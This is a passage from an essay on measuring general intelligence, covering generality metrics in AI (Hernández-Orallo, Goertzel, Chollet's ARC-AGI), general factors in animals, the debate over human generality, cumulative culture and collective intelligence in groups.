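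In 11 of the paper's 13 analyses, which include chess programs, video games and orangutans, the correlation between generality and capability lies between −0.17 and 0.32. An individual system can therefore be high in one and low in the other, and the two are at most weakly correlated in most of the groups.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use these correlations to test Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the claim that *g* matters less among abler people. Hernández-Orallo reports Spearman's original finding that test scores had a mean correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. If the law also applied to individual generality, more capable systems should be less general. Only one of the 13 analyses found a marked decline in generality as capability rose. This is decent evidence against extending the law to individual generality, but it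 has little bearing on Spearman's original law, which is about how strongly different tests correlate within a group. Each abler person's scores could be as even across tests as anyone else's, while the correlations between tests were still lower among abler people.

### Breadth of contexts and speed of learning

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on AGI for decades, measures breadth without a scale of difficulty. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, considers a set of contexts, each consisting of an environment, a goal and a period of time. For each context, he divides the system's expected success by the resources it uses and weights the result by how likely or important the context is. He then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Intellectual breadth is the entropy of these shares *p*:

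$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all of a system's success is in one context and highest when success is spread evenly over all contexts. Goertzel describes breadth as "largely orthogonal" to how well the system optimises. A system that became half as successful in every context would keep the same breadth, because each context's share of the total success would not change.

Measured breadth depends on how one divides the contexts. The following figures assume that every repair takes the same resources. If the contexts are the two appliances, the all-rounder has a breadth of 1 bit and the specialist has 0. If they are ten levels of difficulty, the all-rounder succeeds in five and has 2.3 bits, while the specialist succeeds equally in all ten and has 3.3. With twenty contexts, one for each appliance at each level, both repairers have 3.3 bits. The 2021 measure avoids this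 problem because it needs only a scale of difficulty, not a list of subject areas, so it can detect specialisation that nobody thought to look for.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, has a different objection to measuring what a system can already do. A programmer who knows the tasks in advance can write the answers into a program or supply millions of practice examples, and a high score then reflects the programmer's work. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system rates highly if it starts with little relevant knowledge and, after little experience, becomes skilled at a range of tasks that differ from those it practised on. For example, an apprentice who cannot yet mend anything, but can mend any fault after watching someone do it once, has a capability of zero on a repair shop's ordinary jobs and no successes from which to calculate Goertzel's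 entropy. Chollet would rate this apprentice above an all-rounder who needed twenty years to learn the same repairs.

Chollet's definition separates learning from stored skill, but not breadth from strength. Breadth enters it as the range of tasks over which he averages learning efficiency, and he thinks someone must choose that range. He regards even human intelligence as general only over the sorts of task that matter to people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reply, in effect, that their measure can cover learning too, if each task is to learn something and its difficulty reflects how much help the learner gets, but they left that for later work.

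A system that can solve a broad range of very difficult tasks has to learn, because it could not store all the solutions. Hernández-Orallo assumes that a task's difficulty is the length in bits of its shortest solution, and that the solutions have nothing in common. Storing every solution up to difficulty 10 then takes about 18,000 bits. Storing every solution up to difficulty 40 takes about 86 trillion bits, or 11 terabytes, and each additional bit of difficulty more than doubles the total. Real solutions share parts, so real systems need less storage, but finding and reusing those parts is much of what learning is.

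ARC-AGI-3, the latest series of Chollet's tests, applies his idea through small games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions they needed to complete each level. According to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so in these games it learned from less experience than people did. The count excludes what the model learned in training, though the games are designed to limit that advantage by relying only on basic concepts that everyone has. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

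### Who decides what is hard

The 2021 paper shows that whether more capable programs are less general can depend on the scale of difficulty. It compares 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one scale, a flower is hard to classify if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On the other, it is hard if a decision tree, a program that applies a series of tests to the measurements, needs many tests to classify it. The correlation between generality and capability is −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. The most capable program is a neural network on the first scale and a much simpler statistical method on the second. The most general program also changes, even though every program's answers stay the same.

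Two scales can give different results even if they put every task in the same order. Suppose the repair shop squares each difficulty and divides by 10, so that the scale still runs from 0 to 10. The all-rounder's limit falls from 5 to 2.5, which halves the all-rounder's capability, while the specialist's capability stays at 5. The all-rounder's spread is still zero, because a perfect step remains a perfect step under any rescaling that keeps the tasks in order. Perfect generality is therefore more robust than any particular value of capability.

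The most familiar measure of difficulty is how hard people find a task, but it tends to make machines look uneven. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head is very hard for a person, and a calculator does it instantly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but initially scored poorly on puzzle games that people can solve. On a human scale of difficulty, the model failed at some easy tasks and succeeded at a very hard one. Some of the failures came from the test conditions, since the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of play. GPT-6 Astra's best score likewise rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with such settings, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*,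 reports 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The same model can therefore look patchy or nearly perfect depending on the software around it.

Basing a task's difficulty on how many systems fail it is circular. Adding a thousand copies of one unusual program to the comparison would change which tasks count as hard, and therefore every other system's measured capability and generality. This method also cannot rank tasks that no system has solved.

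In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to avoid the circularity by setting the difficulty before anyone attempts the task. The test-taker continues a series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is to list Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The reference machine is a small language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text. The difficulty in bits depends on how improbable the wording of the rule is under that model, given the start of the series, and on how much text the model has to generate to apply the rule. The test leaves out series with two equally good continuations. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice.

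Twelve language models took the test, and the correlation between a task's difficulty and their success on it was −0.79. That is a strong result given that the difficulties were set in advance and some are beyond what any current model can solve. The scale is still not neutral, because the small model and the models it helps to test all learned from human writing. This probably accounts for some of the agreement, and a rule that is obvious to someone steeped in that writing might be very hard for anyone else. However, the choice of reference machine distorts this scale less than it distorts the Legg–Hutter score. As Hernández-Orallo pointed out in 2018, translating between machines only adds to the difficulty, whereas it can change a Legg–Hutter weight by a large factor.

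The choice of tasks matters as much as the scale. On a test made up entirely of arithmetic, a calculator that is never wrong has perfect generality. Suppose half the repair shop's jobs at every level are now bicycles, which the all-rounder cannot mend. His capability falls from 5 to 2.5 and his generality from infinity to 0.4, although he can mend exactly what he could before.

Averaging scores over a fixed list of subject areas can also hide a lack of breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets great strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and proposes a family of averages that allow this to different degrees. For example, a system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in three areas has the same ordinary average as one that scores 0.6 in each. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root instead gives the uneven system 0 and the even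 one 0.6. This stricter average reveals a missing ability only if that ability is on the list.

Hernández-Orallo suggests generating tasks without relying on anyone's list. The tester picks a level of difficulty, picks a random solution of that difficulty, and then constructs a task that it solves. Every kind of solution then has an equal chance of appearing. But most tasks generated this way would be of no use to anyone, and a system could do well on them and still be unable to do a practical job such as repairing an oven.

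## How general are individual animals and humans?

Researchers who test animals have few tasks to choose from, because the animal must be able to attempt the task and hungry enough to try, and the task must not be so easy or so hard that every individual gets the same score. Most use Spearman's method, testing a few dozen animals of one species instead of schoolboys. As with the hundred pocket calculators, a general factor found this way does not measure how wide a range of problems any one animal can solve.

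### General factors in animals

If other animals have a general factor, it is probably weaker than the human one. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tests and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The average for people across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Squaring these averages shows that two tests typically share about 3 per cent of their variation in animals and 20 to 25 per cent in people. The animal correlations are weak, but Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, note that Poirier's method gave significantly positive results for all four mammal species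 and five of the seven bird species.

Earlier experiments seemed to show a stronger factor. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, cite several in which mice took five learning tests and one factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation, almost as much as *g* does in people. But that percentage depends heavily on the number of tests. Many of these studies use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variation. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is:

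$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

| Number of tests | Unrelated tests (*r* = 0) | Average for animals (*r* = 0.185) | Average for people (*r* = 0.475) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 65% |
| 5 | 20% | 35% | 58% |
| 12 | 8% | 25% | 52% |

By this formula, the mouse results correspond to an average correlation of only about 0.23 to 0.29. Even that may overstate how much general ability the mice have. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) points out that the mouse tests were basically all spatial. Similar tests will correlate whether or not the animals have a more general ability.

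The pigeon results depended heavily on one task. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on four touchscreen tasks, though not every bird completed all of them. The birds learned which picture of a food went with which picture of an animal, adjusted when the rewarded colour kept switching, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and, in a reaction-time task, pecked whichever of eight circles lit up. With all four tasks included, the scores formed two clusters, and neither component had positive loadings for every measure. Without the reaction-time task, every measure loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation.

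Flaim and Blaisdell left reaction time out because they couldn't separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. But even four unrelated measures would give 25 per cent, and two of the four came from the same memory task. Picture matching barely contributed, with a loading of 0.25 at most. Only 18 birds did the memory task, and in a sample that small the correlation between two unrelated tests can easily come out at 0.3 or −0.3. Flaim and Blaisdell call the analyses underpowered. Testing more birds would take a lot of time, because each one needed about 84 days to complete the tasks, not counting preliminary training.

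Aellen and colleagues had a larger sample but even fewer usable tasks. They caught 80 female cleaner fish, a small reef species that eats parasites off other fish, and analysed the results of 69. The fish had to switch plates when the rewarded plate changed, swim around a transparent barrier, and choose whichever of two plates had more squares. They failed a fourth task, tracking a hidden object. The three correlations between the other tasks were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05. Even the two tests of self-control, the barrier task and another in which fish had to eat a less preferred food first, were negatively correlated (−0.28).

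If general health or the basic design of brains made all abilities rise and fall together, these fish should have shown that pattern. Aellen and colleagues take the result as evidence that having a brain does not automatically produce a general factor. They suggest that fish brains may be more modular than those of mammals, with separate parts handling separate problems. This is plausible, but three tasks and one species are weak evidence for a claim about fish in general. *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) cites an experiment on 80 guppies, also with three tasks, that did find a general factor.

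Woodley of Menie and colleagues also claim to find a general factor in the cleaner fish. They averaged each fish's ranks on the three tasks, correlated every task with that average, and obtained positive loadings that accounted for 29.9 per cent of the variation. However, any test tends to correlate with an average that includes it. Three unrelated tests would give 33 per cent by this method, so the result is slightly lower than we would expect if there were no general factor. Adding the fourth task gives 19.3 per cent, while four unrelated tests would give 25 per cent.

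Their other objection is much better. An animal's score on a test is partly luck, and luck weakens correlations. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of two tests, the correlation that researchers observe is on average:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018), in *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, collected 44 studies of 25 species and found that individual animals' performance was only loosely repeatable, with averages between 0.15 and 0.28. If two tests each had a repeatability of 0.28, their expected correlation would be at most 0.28 even if they measured the same ability, and an observed correlation of 0.185 would imply a true correlation of 0.66. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two meta-analyses cover different experiments and scores averaged over many trials are more reliable.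 Still, it means that Poirier's low average correlation does not rule out a substantial general factor.

Other influences raise correlations. A hungry or bold animal may try harder at every task that offers food, however well it reasons. Flaim and Blaisdell accept that this might explain why their birds' scores were similar, since every task used the same apparatus and reward.

Larger samples and retests would help with some of these problems, and a recent experiment on dogs has both. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, gave seven cognitive tasks to 129 dogs, both mixed-breed and from 33 pure breeds, and later retested many of them. They found a common factor above narrower ones, much as in people. By contrast, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports correlations between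 −0.17 and 0.24 among these traits in pheasants. A weak or moderate general factor therefore seems likely in some species, but there is no good reason to expect one in all of them.

Such a factor may not reflect general intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, judged the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted further tests before equating the factor with it. Arden and Zietsch (2017) objected in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Their objection has merit, since Thomson had shown that overlapping but separate elements produce the same pattern of positive correlations. Conversely, animals can have some breadth without such a factor. The cleaner fish managed three quite different laboratory tasks, even though skill at one did not predict skill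 at another.

### Differences between species

A general factor can also reflect differences between species rather than between individuals of the same species. If every chimpanzee beat every macaque at both memory and tool use, the two abilities would be correlated across the species, even if chimpanzees with better memories were no better with tools than other chimpanzees. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, therefore argued for testing many individuals of a single primate species. They tested only 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey, and found evidence of a general factor.

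In comparisons between species, a single factor has accounted for much more of the variation. Amici and colleagues describe a study of 24 primate genera by Deaner and colleagues in which the figure was about 85 per cent. In a study of 62 primate species by Reader and colleagues, it was over 65 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those for mice or pigeons, because averaging over a whole species removes most of the luck in individual scores and hides differences between individuals. Separate skills may also have evolved together because the same way of life favoured them. Living in groups, for example, might reward both social coordination and reasoning by analogy.

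Amici and colleagues reanalysed data from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species, which had been tested on 17 tasks with comparable procedures. Differences between species that held across all the tasks accounted for 17 per cent of the variation, and differences confined to one kind of task, such as memory or self-control, accounted for another 17 per cent. Individuals within a species hardly differed, but this finding is less informative than it looks because each animal had only one to six trials on many tasks. The differences between species suggest that some primate species are abler than others across a range of tasks, although each also has its own strengths.

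This kind of comparison is closer to the goal-based definition of intelligence because it concerns what animals can do, not only how they differ from others of their species. The result still depends on the tasks. A test of finding thousands of buried seeds would favour nutcrackers, birds that live on seeds they have buried, over nearly every primate.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

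The usual argument for human generality is that people master skills that evolution cannot have prepared them for. The oldest known writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read, yet nearly any child can now learn to. People also learn to fly aircraft and prove theorems. No other animal has acquired anything like this range of skills.

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this impression is an illusion. They say evolution made people very good at what mattered for survival, and people fail to notice how much lies outside that range. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while playing chess is the reverse. Walking feels simple only because the ability evolved over such a long time. They also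 say that calling humans general is circular if "general" means able to do what humans do.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. It is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. Taken alone, this shows that human ability is limited in strength but not that it is narrow, since someone could be moderately good at everything. It becomes an argument about breadth if difficulty is measured by computing effort, because people then do badly at some fairly easy tasks, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers and looking several moves ahead, despite doing well at harder ones like walking over rough ground. That unevenness lowers people's score on the measure of generality that Hernández-Orallo and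 colleagues use.

Echolocation, the ability to locate objects by their echoes, is a less clear example. Goldfeder and colleagues mention it as something people cannot do at a high level. Yet some blind people learn to find and recognise objects by clicking their tongues and listening. They could not catch a moth this way, as a bat can, but the skill is useful to them even though humans did not evolve to echolocate.

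Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis meant that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. Given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. Universal intelligence, in the Legg–Hutter sense, would mean acting well across all computable environments, and people can be called general without claiming that they do this.

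Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to colour a 10-by-10 grid black or white. A rule that sorts these pictures into "yes" and "no" without any pattern would take about 10<sup>30</sup> bits to store, and a brain has perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections. People could therefore learn almost none of the possible rules.

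The calculation is correct, but it applies to every finite system. No computer could store such a rule either, so the calculation cannot show that people are more specialised than a machine might be. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, generality has to be defined relative to some set of problems worth solving. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A cheap computer with unlimited memory can also carry out any computation, but it may learn nothing by itself. Someone has to supply the program, and finding the right one within a lifetime takes much more ability than running it.

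Much of this dispute is over which comparison to use. People are unusually broad compared with other animals on problems that have some regularity, but they are extremely narrow relative to all possible problems, as is everything else. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that neither comparison makes human abilities a natural upper limit or a complete list of what matters.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

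Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills, so it does not need to have every skill in advance.

They reach this proposal by sorting existing definitions according to whether a system must *do* tasks or *learn* them, and whether the tasks are all possible ones, those humans can do, or only the important ones. They then require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, a definition based on matching a well-educated adult is inconsistent, because humans aren't general. They reject the Legg–Hutter definition as infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable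 environments. This last criticism is misplaced, because the Legg–Hutter score measures how well a system does and can rank two systems even if neither does well everywhere.

SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, although they object to his use of the word "general" and to making human intelligence the benchmark. Like his definition, SAI has the main advantage of giving no credit for memorised answers, but it also requires a choice of tasks. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns to control robots quickly, comparing their speeds doesn't show which is more adaptable. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to those with "utility" but leave its exact definition open, calling it largely orthogonal to their argument. The definition matters for measurement, however, because different definitions of utility could reverse the ranking.

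A system that can learn to beat humans at any human task would still be quite general. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid calling it general because its range is finite, but under a definition that allows degrees it would be more general than any person. They disagree with advocates of AGI mainly about how to reach that level of ability. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and their slogan is that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

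The argument behind the slogan is that a system with finite resources, such as energy, has less for each task as it takes on more. Learning conflicting tasks can also make a neural network worse at both. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. The argument is strong for unrelated tasks but weaker where one task helps with another, as reading helps with law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture and also played puzzle games, which shows that a broad system can do very hard specialised work, but not that it beats an equally expensive specialist.

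They add that a broad system may recover its strength by sending each problem to a specialised part. This is a reasonable prediction about design, but a system with specialised parts can still be general in the sense that it covers many kinds of problem, as a hospital does.

### What people inherit from one another

Nobody who practises medicine worked it out alone, yet both sides of this dispute describe abilities such as chess and medicine as though they belonged to the person who has them. In cumulative culture, people learn skills from others, improve some of them slightly, and pass them on, until the result is more than any one person could invent in a lifetime. Burkart and colleagues find support for a related idea about animals, the cultural intelligence approach, which holds that individuals build many of their skills from what they learn socially while growing up.

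In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a human example. The explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, made cakes from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B<sub>1</sub>, and prepared it in a way that reduced the danger. The explorers ate nardoo without following the whole procedure and grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The men were already exhausted, so this was not a controlled test of intelligence, but it shows that experienced adults could not quickly work out what local people had learned as children.

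Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend this into a theory of invention. They regard a society as a collective brain in which ideas pass between people. They argue that most inventions are recombinations, lucky accidents or small improvements, and that inventions come faster when more people are in contact, copy accurately and try different things. In their theory, a person's talent matters less than the number of ideas they encounter.

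The theory depends on people being exceptionally good at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes roughly a third. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the children dealt with an adult of their own species while a parent sat nearby, whereas the apes dealt with a different species.

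That objection has less force against an experiment by Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, in which groups learned mainly from their own members. The researchers gave chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught, imitated and shared rewards with one another, and those who did this most got furthest. The box was a human artefact, and even small children have seen many of those, but its three stages resemble cumulative culture much more closely than a single trick does.

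If knowledge depends on the group, small groups should have trouble keeping it. Henrich (2004) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α, but results vary with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better. In a population of *N* learners, average skill *z* changes each generation by:

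$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

A larger population has more chances of a lucky improvement, so it can maintain skills that are harder to copy. A skill needs about 620 learners to survive if α is 7 times β, and about 4,500 if α is 9 times β. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for this pattern by counting the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten island societies used around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, but the Trobriand Islands had 19 for 8,000 people, while Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000.

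Critics have questioned both the model and the data. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that the models yield the effect only under implausible conditions, such as learners being able to find and copy the best practitioner, which a child who learns mostly from a parent cannot do. It also cites studies of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of going hungry predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does. Supporters answer that mainland groups trade ideas with their neighbours, so a group's size is a poor measure of how many people share its knowledge. Islands are therefore a better test, but a sample of ten is too small to settle the matter, especially since several of the island populations share ancestors.

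The most disputed case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older sites there but not in later ones, and when Europeans arrived, the island's perhaps 4,000 people had a much smaller toolkit than mainland Australians. Henrich attributes the losses to isolation, not to any change in individual intelligence. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2006) argues instead that the technology was adequate for the conditions. People may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort. The archaeological record rarely shows whether people still wanted the tools that disappeared, so Tasmania is weak evidence for the theory.

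Experiments allow controls that the history of islands does not, but their results are mixed. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) had people learn image editing over ten "generations". Those who could learn from five predecessors improved much more than those who had one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with paper aeroplanes. Flights became longer over the generations when people saw one predecessor's plane, but not when they saw two or four. Comparing several designs may have overloaded their memory, and more contacts help only if learners can tell which example to copy.

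There is good evidence that groups can improve a tool without anyone knowing why it works. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to move weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. People worked in a chain, each seeing the previous person's last two attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. A wheel with four movable weights is simple enough to improve by tinkering, but a vaccine is too complex for that, so the study does not show that understanding is unimportant in general.

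### A person without inherited knowledge

No ethical experiment could raise a child without any culture, and the few children who have grown up in isolation also suffered neglect. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who never had access to a sign language give partial evidence. They have jobs, handle money and communicate with gestures they invented. But Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) reported in *Number without a language model* that these adults could not reliably match the number of objects in two sets when there were more than three. The sample was small, and the adults had also missed most schooling. Still, the result suggests that people learn even exact counting, which educated people regard as elementary, largely from others.

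History supports the same conclusion. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all that time people with brains much like ours had no writing, mathematics or metalworking. Many had little use for them, but they took so long to appear that one person starting from nothing would be very unlikely to develop more than a small part of them.

A person without inherited knowledge could still learn. They might be almost as general as anyone else by Chollet's standard, which credits quick learning, though some of the habits that make learning quick, such as counting and taking notes, are themselves inherited. But they would be able to do far less. They could probably find shelter, learn the habits of local animals and solve simple problems of many different kinds, but would fail at nearly every hard one. In the terms used for the repair shop, most of the loss would be in capability,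 while generality might fall only a little. The readiness to learn almost anything belongs largely to the individual, but it took other people thousands of generations to work out most of what an educated adult can do with it.

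## Do groups have a general factor of ability, as individuals do?

The fact that people get most of their knowledge from others does not show that some groups are generally abler than others. A committee that plans well might be bad at puzzles. Since 2010, psychologists have given groups a series of joint tasks and used factor analysis to look for a common factor in their scores, much as Spearman did with schoolboys' marks. Researchers have recently done the same with groups of AI agents.

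### The collective intelligence factor

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual matrix puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played draughts against a computer. All ten correlations between the first five tasks were positive, averaging 0.28. The first factor, which the researchers call collective intelligence, or *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the next for 18 per cent.

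If the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain 20 per cent of the variance. Chance can raise that figure in a small sample, but the threshold in Woolley and colleagues' comparison with random data was about 28 per cent, so 43 per cent is more than noise. That figure is an average, though, and the factor explains much more of the variance in some tasks than in others, as the table shows.

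| Joint task | Correlation with *c* | Variation that *c* accounts for | Correlation with draughts score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.86 | 74% | 0.38 |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% | 0.44 |
| Shopping plan | 0.66 | 44% | 0.39 |
| Moral judgement | 0.42 | 18% | 0.37 |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% | 0.17 |

A group's *c* score therefore reflects how well it solves puzzles and types much more than how many ideas it has. The score still predicted the draughts results better than any single joint task did, with a correlation of 0.52. The sample was only 40 groups, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72.

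In a second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. The final task this time was to design a building under strict rules, and groups' scores on it had a correlation of 0.28 with *c*, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025). Several of the same researchers later tested another 68 groups on a longer series of tasks. The first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that could only exchange text messages (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, 2014).

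Across Woolley and colleagues' two experiments, *c* correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.

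*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the general factor, *c*, accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, almost exactly as in 2010. The best predictor of *c* was how members worked together, including whether the abler ones did more of the work. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team worked, described this as about twice as important as the members' individual skill.

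With so many groups, chance is not a plausible explanation for the positive correlations. A shared flaw in the method could still explain them, because all 22 studies came from the same research team. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that only about half of these studies had been published, and that the pooled analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

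### Is it only the members' ability?

A common factor can appear in groups whose members never meet. Suppose a researcher sorts people at random into groups of *n*, tests everyone separately and adds up the scores in each group. Let *r* be the correlation between two tests among individuals, and let σ<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>b</sub> be the spreads of their scores. The correlation between the groups' totals is then:

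$$\frac{n\,r\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_a \times \sqrt{n}\,\sigma_b} = r$$

The groups' totals correlate exactly as strongly as the individuals' scores. For people taking ordinary mental tests, the correlation would be about 0.45 to 0.50, well above the 0.28 that Woolley and colleagues found in groups that did interact. The tasks in that study were more varied than those in an intelligence test, and probably noisier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But a positive correlation between group tasks is not by itself evidence that a group has any ability beyond its members'.

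The case for a separate group factor therefore depends on the weak correlation between *c* and members' intelligence. If *c* were just the sum of what the members can do, their average intelligence should predict it well, but a correlation of 0.15 means average intelligence accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in *c*.

*Smart groups of smart people* reports three experiments by Bates and Gupta with 312 people. The groups' scores had a common factor, *c*, but the members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. On this evidence, *c* mostly reflects the members' individual intelligence.

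Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta's tasks were closer to those in an ordinary IQ test, and IQ should matter less for a task such as planning a shopping trip. In an experiment by Rowe and colleagues with 29 groups, members' average IQ correlated 0.69 with the group's score on matrix puzzles but only 0.24 with its total over five tasks. But the choice of tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because Woolley and colleagues tested both individuals and groups on matrix puzzles in their first experiment, and the correlation was just 0.19. Neither sample is large, but the gap is too wide to attribute comfortably to chance, and nobody has explained it.

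Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson doubt that groups have much of a general factor. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), they reanalysed six samples and concluded that the general factor accounts for little of the variation on many of the tasks, as with brainstorming in the table above. Credé said in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that a team's performance depends on too many things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills, for one general factor to predict it.

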